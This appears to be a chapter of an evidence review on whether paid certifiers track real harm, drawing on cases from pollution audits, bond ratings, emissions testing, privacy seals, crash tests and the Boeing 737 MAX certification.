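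Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no such jump at the other plants. The bonuses may therefore have made auditors report more accurately. But they began at every reformed plant at once, and the researchers had also shown auditors how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings, which might have made them more careful even without a bonus. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants after one of their clients there had received a surprise repeat visit. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the fear of being checked may matter by itself. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

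The Gujarat experiment shows that the old system as a whole produced false certificates, but the main fault may have been that nobody checked the auditors. A government that only moved auditors' pay to a central pool therefore couldn't count on getting the same result.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They once sold their ratings to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors still paid S&P.

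In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's ratings of bonds issued from 1971 to 1978 with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average rise at a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That was worth about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year, to the issuer. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, a pattern that a general change of standards would not easily explain.

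A higher rating is not necessarily less accurate, though, since S&P may have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch, ratings from agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those from agencies paid by investors. The proposed reason is that companies share more private information with an agency they have hired. Both studies can be right, because an agency that learns more about its clients and also becomes slightly generous to them can get better at telling good bonds from bad while rating all of them too high. Investors who know the ratings are generous can allow for it.

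Later evidence from other kinds of debt is much worse for the agencies. Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) reports that a study of 30 years of Moody's data found no defaults among A-rated government debt, but default rates of 1.8% for A-rated corporate bonds and 27.2% for A-rated securities built from mortgages and other loans. A summary of research on the different kinds of debt in Review of Finance reports that agencies were most generous to whichever kind was earning them the most at the time. Honest error about complicated new products may explain some of the difference in default rates, but it wouldn't explain that pattern.

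Charging investors instead doesn't reliably solve the problem, since payment by users protects the public only if those users want accurate information. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Regulations make it costly for some investors to hold bonds with poor ratings, so those investors may welcome an inflated rating on a risky, high-interest bond.

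### More inspectors, more passes

In New York State, car owners choose among thousands of private garages for the compulsory exhaust test. The state sets the price, so garages can't compete on it, and most want the owner's repair business. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

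Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 after adjusting for location and the car's age, mileage and model. Only 7% of cars failed, so roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The pass rate rose more steeply with the first few competing garages. Over the four years, the increase amounted to at least 39,000 extra passes.

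Two findings suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Among garages that did compete, leniency increased about four times as much near rivals at new garages, which badly needed customers, as at established ones.

Nearby rivals raised the pass rate for cars from before 2001 but had almost no effect on newer cars. Passes were easier to fake for the older cars. A mechanic can fake a pass by erasing the fault codes in the car's computer, but the car's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on the older cars and only one on newer ones. Bennett and colleagues don't regard their result as definitive proof that competition caused the higher pass rates, because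 garages choose where to open.

The effect of competition is also small compared with the amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail get a fraudulent pass. One more garage nearby adds about one percentage point to that. Most of the leniency must come from something else, probably the wish to keep customers who could drive a little further to another garage.

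Lizzeri's result that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure depends on buyers paying more for products they know to be good. Nobody pays extra for a car because its exhaust test was strict. The owner needs a pass to drive legally, and a pass from a lenient garage serves that purpose as well as one from a strict garage. Because owners choose the garage and the people who breathe the fumes do not, competition favours the garages that pass the most cars.

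Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that bond ratings became more generous when a third agency entered the market. But Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality ...*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to risk after Egan-Jones also began to rate it. Egan-Jones was competing for investors, who could now compare the two ratings. Its coverage also seems to have put pressure on company managers. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their firm, but no such association with S&P coverage.

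### When reputation is enough

Clients will pay for certification only if people believe the certifier, so a certifier may refuse to give undeserved approval even for a large fee. Covitz and Harrison (2004) tested this argument in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, using about 2,000 rating changes to measure how far investors had anticipated downgrades. If agencies delayed downgrades to please their clients, investors should often have learned the bad news first. Covitz and Harrison concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest, though their data predate the collapse of mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008.

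Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* describes more recent support from a study of 537 companies between 2003 and 2015. Agencies paid by issuers rated high-risk companies more accurately and were much less likely to misjudge those that later went bankrupt. Giving a good grade to a company that soon fails is an embarrassing and very public mistake. These findings are somewhat hard to reconcile with the 1970s evidence, in which bonds with lower credit quality were among those whose ratings rose.

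Even in Gujarat, reputation kept a few honest auditors in business, but it did little to make audits more accurate across the market. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that old-system plants had hired. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the repeat readings found, though a few firms were close to accurate. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this could be chance. The more accurate auditor's clients also faced 22% fewer costly penalties. The likely explanation is that the regulator knew which auditors were honest, so cleaner plants could show that they were clean by hiring them, while dirty plants hired others.

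These cases suggest that reputation disciplines paid certifiers when their mistakes come to light quickly, people can trace the mistakes to the certifier, and those who notice can hire or trust someone else. Defaults on ordinary corporate bonds roughly meet these conditions, but false exhaust tests don't, because nobody can trace a city's air pollution to a particular garage.

Certifiers' fear for their reputations can also make certificates worse. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, rating agencies protected their reputations by giving lower ratings. The agencies issued more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. A certifier that expects blame only for passing bad products may fail more products, both good and bad.

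### From pollution and bonds to safety

The same pressures could make safety certifiers lenient. In 2011, New York authorities accused four vehicle inspectors of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for vehicles they had never tested, under a program meant to keep unsafe cars off the road (Automotive Fleet, 2011). There is good reason to be wary whenever a firm picks its own safety certifier, as AI companies do when they hire auditors. But we can't infer the size of the effect at a well-funded testing laboratory from its size in Gujarat, where clients often paid less than an honest audit cost. Aircraft makers also have more reason to want an honest assessment than factories do, because they lose a great deal when their products crash, while a factory loses little when its waste water poisons a river.

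The Gujarat auditors could have found the truth with ordinary equipment. They failed because they had no reason to look for it or report it, and better incentives could fix that. An honest, well-paid safety certifier may still not know about a dangerous fault, and changing who pays won't help unless it also leads to better tests.

Repeat measurements are also harder to copy in aviation. The nearest equivalent is the US Federal Aviation Administration's comparison of its own findings with Boeing's, but two teams that rely on the same mistaken assumption will agree. A second team of testers would almost certainly miss a very rare fault in an airliner, whoever hired them, whereas a pollution reading takes a day to repeat and a bad bond eventually defaults.

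## Accident and fraud rates among certified and uncertified organisations and products

Researchers can check a certifier's work by repeating its tests or by comparing the accident and fraud rates of the firms or products it certified with those of the rest. If the certified ones do better, it may be because safer firms are more likely to apply and pass (a selection effect) or because getting certified makes firms safer (a treatment effect).

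Suppose that factories without a certificate average 5 injuries a year for every 100 workers, and certified factories average 3. The certified factories were already safer before they applied, with an average of 4. Over the same years, injuries at similar factories that never applied fell from 4 to 3.75. The certified factories would probably have improved about as much without certification, so the treatment effect is the further fall from 3.75 to 3, or 20%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The estimate is wrong if something else changed only at the certified factories, for example if they hired a manager who cared about safety and also wanted the certificate.

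A buyer choosing between suppliers can use the gap between 3 and 5 whatever caused it, but a government considering making the certificate compulsory needs to know how much of the gap is due to certification itself. Any part that comes from which factories choose to apply will disappear once they all have to.

A seal that is easy to get can also lead to adverse selection, because the firms that want it most may be the ones that customers would otherwise distrust. A privacy seal for websites is a well-documented example.

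### The TRUSTe seal

In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's member list with safety data on about half a million of the most visited websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software automatically gave each web form a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed sites' downloadable programs on virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman also made this comparison for BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal linked to the Better Business Bureau.

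| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy certified sites | Untrustworthy share of other sites | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% | 2.4 |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Based on Edelman's counts, the odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 for a typical site and 17 to 1 for a certified one. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but seeing the seal should have made a visitor more suspicious.

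TRUSTe's seal was easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own accounts of their practices, and some of its rules only repeated legal requirements, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. One member site belonged to Direct Revenue, whose advertising software reinstalled itself after removal, sometimes disguised as a printer driver. Another, MaxMoolah, offered "free" gifts, and an email address given to it received 485 messages a week.

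Edelman found that the TRUSTe seal remained associated with untrustworthiness after adjusting for traffic and type of site, and in a separate analysis of only sites with forms or downloads. These checks were needed because popular commercial sites may offer more forms and downloads for SiteAdvisor to test, which alone could make them seem worse.

If visitors had known all this, the seal should have become worthless and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors learned slowly and still trusted the seal because reputable companies had it first. The membership records fit this explanation. None of the 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 5.4% in the table covers only members among the most visited sites.) But Edelman had no measurements of sites' behaviour in the 1990s and had to assume it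 was the same as their later behaviour.

BBBOnLine had stricter requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and BBBOnLine staff evaluated them in detail. However, its good result is based on very few sites. If its seal had been unrelated to trustworthiness, about 7 of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy on average, with about a 7% chance of 3 or fewer. Edelman writes that the advantage held among complex sites, but the coefficient in his table for those sites is negative, which may be a misprint. The programme also attracted few members and later closed to new applicants.

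TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it was approved. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. TRUSTe said that, of the four certified sites Edelman had singled out, two were no longer in the programme, one was listed only because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme.

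The failure rate doesn't help TRUSTe much, since it doesn't show whether the right applicants failed. The database error is a fairer objection, but similar errors would have to account for more than half of the 50 untrustworthy sites for certified sites to look as good as the rest. TRUSTe's strongest point is that SiteAdvisor didn't measure compliance with TRUSTe's privacy rules. A site could comply with them and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, so general conduct was the right thing to measure. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

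*Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security* (Listokin, 2015) tried to test whether certification changed how sites behaved. It matched certified sites with uncertified ones of similar traffic and industry, then compared how each group changed between 2007 and 2015. Sites that gained the TRUSTe seal after 2007 became almost 5% less likely than their matches to get a good trust score. Certified sites also became more likely to have suffered a reported data breach. The trust score result didn't hold for sites that had the seal throughout, and neither measure is a good guide to privacy. Listokin compared several privacy measures and found that they barely agreed with one another. The safest reading is that she found no sign of improvement.

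In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case.

### Safety certificates for workplaces

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. It required workplaces to have processes and procedures but didn't require a low injury rate, so a workplace could easily have earned a certificate through paperwork alone.

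Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated that certification cut cases by a further 20%, and cases that required a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

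The sample was fairly small, at roughly 300 certified workplaces according to BSI's *Prioritizing people*. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, certifiers provided the certification records through a trade association. BSI and Bureau Veritas both sell certification, so they have a reason to promote the result. More importantly, workplaces chose when to apply, and a company that had just decided to take safety seriously might have improved without the certificate. Employers also record the injuries themselves, and a certificate could lead them to record more carefully or give them a reason to leave cases out.

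*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification, among 211 publicly listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger at companies with more complex and closely linked operations. Here too, the manufacturers had chosen to apply for certification. Nor does certification reliably bring improvement. When injuries before and after certification were compared at three companies in Iran, only one had improved.

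Even if the whole 20% difference exists because safer organisations are more likely to get certified, the certificate is still useful to a customer who wants a safer supplier, though it would be much less useful as a legal requirement.

### Crash tests and deaths on the road

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crash-tests cars and grades them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its side test, a 1,500-kilogram barrier shaped like the front of a pickup or SUV hits the driver's side at 50 kilometres an hour. Engineers measure how far the side caves in and what happens to two dummies the size of small women. A carmaker can't avoid a bad grade by declining to apply, which prevents the usual adverse selection.

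*IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund) compared the grades with deaths in American crashes from 2000 to 2009. Every car studied had side airbags for the head and torso as standard, so airbags alone couldn't explain the differences. The last column adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight.

| Grade for protecting the driver | Driver deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes | Reduction in risk compared with "poor" |
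|---|---|---|
| Good | 92 | 70% |
| Acceptable | 136 | 64% |
| Marginal | 190 | 49% |
| Poor | 347 | – |

Teoh and Lund recalculated these grades without the dummy in the back seat because they were studying drivers, so the grades differ slightly from the ones buyers saw. Under the published grades, cars rated good still had a much lower death rate than cars rated poor (91 against 277), but cars rated marginal did slightly better than those rated acceptable.

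Good cars also had 65% fewer deaths per registered vehicle in rear crashes, which the side test doesn't imitate. Teoh and Lund's explanation is that a stronger passenger compartment helps in every kind of crash. Careful drivers might also be more likely to buy good cars. Counting deaths per crash removes most of the effect of careful drivers crashing less often, and the result was about the same. Poor cars might still have had worse crashes, and adjusting for age and sex wouldn't fully correct for that. The IIHS paid for this study of its own ratings, so an independent replication would be valuable.

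Results for IIHS's frontal tests are weaker. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated cars, but not in every group of vehicles. A newer test imitates a crash in which only the front corner of the car hits something. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of cars rated good in this test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, but *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* describes the 5% reduction as not statistically significant.

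The 12% figure covers all frontal crashes because the federal data don't identify the kind that the test imitates. If those crashes accounted for a quarter of frontal deaths, and the grade made no difference in other frontal crashes, a 12% overall reduction in risk would require a reduction of about 48% in those crashes. An earlier IIHS study put their share at about a quarter, but it counted serious injuries as well as deaths and included only cars that had done well in an older test.

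Carmakers responded to the tests. In 2003, 17% of the cars that IIHS tested got a good grade in the side test, and by 2010 every car it tested did. Almost every car now gets a good grade in the corner test too. The ratings may therefore have made cars much safer, but a grade that every new car gets can't help a buyer choose between cars.

*The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* studies the measurements behind the grades and links each one to drivers' risk of death, even though at least 75% of the cars were already within the "good" range for most measurements. The risk was 30% lower in cars whose pillar between the front and back doors moved 10 centimetres less into the car during the test. A voluntary scheme might need coarse grades to attract applicants, but IIHS doesn't.

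### Hospitals and restaurants

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays only hospitals that meet federal standards. A hospital can show that it meets them by getting accredited by a private body, usually the Joint Commission, or by passing a state inspection. Accreditation costs more and has more prestige.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared accredited hospitals with hospitals that state agencies inspected, using data on about 4,400 hospitals and 4.2 million Medicare patients. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. The difference wasn't statistically significant at the threshold the researchers had set in advance. For six common kinds of surgery, the death rate was 2.4%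 in both groups. Fewer medical patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted within 30 days (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated their experience slightly better at state-inspected hospitals.

Lam and colleagues' results show that the more prestigious certificate is a poor guide to which hospital is safer. They don't show that inspecting hospitals is useless, because both groups were inspected. A difference of 4 deaths per 1,000 medical patients would matter a great deal if it were real and accreditation caused it, but accredited hospitals also tend to be larger and more urban, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for that.

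In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a grade of A, B or C for hygiene to display in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness then fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. This once looked like clear evidence that grades made restaurants safer by giving them a new reason to keep their kitchens clean.

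Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined that result with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had raised illnesses in Southern California in the years before grading, so the return to normal looked like an effect of the grades. Illnesses fell by the same amount in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. This is a serious problem for the original estimate, because difference-in-differences works only if the comparison group would otherwise have followed the same path.

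But both teams studied whether displaying grades made the whole county healthier. Comparing counties can't show whether a restaurant with an A is less likely to make people ill than one with a C, which is what a diner wants to know. The grades could be somewhat useful for identifying safer restaurants even if displaying them prevented no illness.

### Seals on personal-care products

Some seals have no record of outcomes. A 2026 peer-reviewed analysis of safety seals on personal-care products found that none required laboratory tests. A certifier that only reads the ingredient list can't detect contaminants or ingredients the maker left out, and both appear to be common. Schultz and colleagues tested 113 personal-care and cleaning products and found that 85% contained a harmful chemical not listed on the label, according to EHN's *Study finds widespread mislabeling and contamination in personal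 care and cleaning products*.

The analysis of seals came from the research institute of Million Marker, which runs its own seal based on chemical testing and yearly retesting. It therefore has an interest in showing that other seals are inadequate. At least one other certifier, NSF, also tests personal-care products for metals and microbes as part of its certification.

A seal can also be misleading if its criteria allow hazardous ingredients. *Analyzing the landscape of “clean” products for textured hair* uses hazard scores from a public database to assess hair products that the American retailer Target marks as "clean". According to Snow (2026), in *‘Clean’ beauty products for textured hair often contain hidden hazards*, the researchers concluded that the label does not reliably indicate that a product is free of hazardous chemicals.

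None of this is evidence that certified products injure more or fewer people. A sensitive laboratory test can find traces too small to matter, and a hazard score leaves out how much of an ingredient reaches the body. To estimate a seal's diagnostic value, someone would have to compare test results for products with and without it. That would be far quicker than waiting for illnesses that may take decades to appear.

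### Testing, grades, money and follow-up

Crash ratings have most of the features one would want in a certificate. IIHS tests the product itself, reports several grades, and takes its funding from insurers, who lose money when people get hurt. But the other cases don't clearly show that these features explain which schemes track harm.

Workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 had fewer injuries, even though their certifiers examined procedures, issued a simple pass and charged the workplaces they certified. Los Angeles inspectors worked for the county, inspected kitchens directly and regularly, and gave graded results, but nobody has shown that displaying the grades reduced illness. Who pays the certifier matters, but it can't explain the difference between the two website seals, because both charged their members. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine up to $7,000.

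A more important factor may be how much harder it is for a bad applicant to pass than for a good one. A dangerous factory that wants a safety certificate has to set up training, inspections and records that a well-run factory probably already has. That discourages the worst applicants and may improve some of the others. A spyware company that wanted TRUSTe's seal had to describe its website's privacy practices acceptably, which was easy and didn't involve its software. Direct testing is valuable if it measures something that kills people, because a manufacturer can't get a bad product through a crash test by describing it well. In Teoh and Lund's study, how well the car's structure held up was the only component of the grade that still predicted deaths when they considered all the components together.

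More grades help only if they separate products that differ in risk. Most of the benefit in the side test came from avoiding a poor grade, and going from acceptable to good reduced the risk by 16%. A pass-fail label that failed only the poor cars would have given buyers much of the useful information, at least until carmakers improved those cars.

Certifiers need to follow up because products and firms change after they pass. TRUSTe skipped many of the annual reviews it had promised, and outsiders seem to have found violations that it missed. Carolyn Hodge, defending TRUSTe in a comment below its reply, said that some companies had left the programme because Edelman pointed them out. NSF's certification of dietary supplements includes two site audits a year, but *Dietary supplements in integrative oncology* notes that NSF doesn't necessarily test every batch. How often a certifier should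 check depends on how quickly the product can change, so a yearly check may be enough for a car design but far too infrequent for a website.

Researchers can judge these schemes only because the harms are common. Teoh and Lund had data on 357 driver deaths over about 53 million vehicle-years, but still couldn't clearly distinguish the two middle grades. Aviation regulators have no such record when they decide whether a new airliner is safe for passengers.

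## The Boeing 737 MAX: certified as compliant and unsafe

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new airliner, a regulator must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. A maker that modifies an existing model can apply for an amended certificate, and the regulator then mainly reviews the changes. On 8 March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted Boeing an amended certificate for the first version of the 737 MAX, which was derived from an aircraft the agency had certified in 1967. On 29 October 2018 a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

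The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a very detailed account of what went wrong. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, and they criticize both Boeing and the FAA harshly. But they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records to draw on, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found many of the same weaknesses.

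### One sensor, with the pilot as backup

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. It did this without any command from the pilots, most of whom didn't know it existed.

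The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from just one. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The same thing had happened to the Lion Air aircraft the day before. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew knew nothing about it.

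Boeing relied on pilots to respond if MCAS malfunctioned. The FAA assumed in its guidance that they would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing noted this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the rules didn't require it to.

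Using the pilot as a backup is a form of redundancy. Engineers depend on redundancy because they can't test a system for long enough to show that it is reliable enough for an airliner. Downer (2017) explains in *The Aviation Paradox* that if two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But the calculation is wrong if one failure makes the other more likely.

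With MCAS, a false sensor reading also set off a barrage of confusing warnings, which made it harder for the crew to cope. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in a million flights, and one crew in 100 can't cope. If the two failures were independent, there would be one crash every 100 million flights. If half of all crews failed when faced with those warnings, there would be one every 2 million flights, or 50 times as many.

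The airlines may share some of the blame. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs that its mechanic offered as proof of work on the sensor. But both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. An airliner also has to survive ordinary maintenance mistakes, so a design that lets one bad sensor cause a crash is unsafe even if a better mechanic would have caught the fault.

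### A new system described as an old one

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, it had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

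At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who gave permission didn't hear about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval of the redesign with the request to the FAA.

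Boeing didn't repeat its failure analysis after the redesign. The FAA was partly to blame for its own ignorance. Courthouse News reports that government staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes to the system, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not.

Even so, both Boeing and the FAA concluded that the process had complied with the rules. In December 2018 Boeing presented the FAA with several gaps in its analysis of MCAS, but concluded that none was a violation. The FAA also found no noncompliance in a draft review in February 2019. Both were judging their own work, but the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General also concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It found that the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in existing models, and that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's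 safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The software that brought down the MAX was compliant, but Boeing did violate the aircraft's certificate in one respect. The approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, and on more than 80% of MAX aircraft the alert didn't work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines. But the FAA said its safety regulations had never required the alert.

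### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who are supposed to represent the agency's interests. Boeing surveyed its delegated staff in 2016, and 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", while 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

At least some of these employees noticed the right problems. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, one raised concerns about false sensor readings and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the FAA didn't hear about them. At least four delegated employees knew about the ten-second test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them informed the agency.

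In Gujarat, auditors had little reason to look for the truth. At Boeing, staff had found important parts of it, but the information stayed inside the company. A better test of MCAS wouldn't have helped the FAA unless somebody had also passed on the result.

Taking the work away from Boeing might not have been enough either. The House committee describes cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns.

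### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved when it shouldn't. On 3 December it completed an estimate that, if pilots had this advice but Boeing didn't fix MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, with more than 2,900 deaths. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45, so that is one crash every two or three years.

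The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which the agency expected to be ready by July 2019. The decision is easier to understand in light of the risk over those seven months. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the estimate would amount to one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. A fleet averaging 400 aircraft would fly about 230 aircraft-years in seven months, which implies a 2.5% chance of another crash before the fix.

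But the FAA had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If the other assumptions stay the same, the results change like this:

| Pilots who fail to react properly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash within seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 77 | 12% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |

The FAA had no good basis for choosing the top row. According to HSToday, the inspector general later found that the agency lacked numerical data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. Boeing's simulator test and the experience of the two Lion Air crews were both reasons to doubt the assumption. One crew had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot to tell them what to do.

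Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, defended the decision to keep the aircraft flying. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed its emergency directive was sufficient. An honest regulator could have made that mistake about the evidence. It is harder to excuse how little the estimate seems to have influenced the people in charge. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, later told investigators that he wasn't familiar with the estimate's details. In February 2019 he and other officials described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

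### Statements and a test flight

The day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA told other countries that it had no data to draw conclusions or act on. The following evening its acting head, Dan Elwell, said that a review of the MAX had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding it. China, Britain, France and several other countries had already grounded it. The FAA did so on 13 March, after Boeing showed it how closely the two flights matched and reported that a part from the wreckage was in a position consistent with MCAS having activated.

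Some FAA engineers in Seattle had wanted to act sooner. Newser's *Watchdog* reports that one engineer's preliminary analysis suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. But AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* quotes the inspector general's finding that emails from those days support the FAA's explanation that it wanted better data, so it would be unfair to treat the official statements as simple public relations. The first flight data were hard to interpret, and some information suggested that MCAS might not have been involved.

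The statements were still misleading as guidance for passengers. Before certification, a maker has to show that its design is safe. After two crashes in five months, the FAA wanted proof that the design was dangerous, and it cited the lack of that proof as a reason to keep flying. The FAA could have accurately said that it didn't yet know whether the crashes had the same cause, which would have reassured passengers much less.

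In September 2020 Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew the redesigned MAX himself. The flight was a good way to show his sincerity, and an experienced pilot might notice awkward controls or confusing procedures, but it provided almost no evidence about rare faults. An unsafe aircraft that crashes once in 100,000 flights will land safely on the other 99,999, so a safe test flight has a diagnostic value of about 1.00001.

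The technical review provided better evidence of safety. The new software compares both sensors, and pilots now have to train in a simulator. The FAA itself determined whether the changes complied with its rules, instead of delegating that work, and cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. But the review had a serious flaw. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which Boeing and the FAA had misjudged in the original certification.

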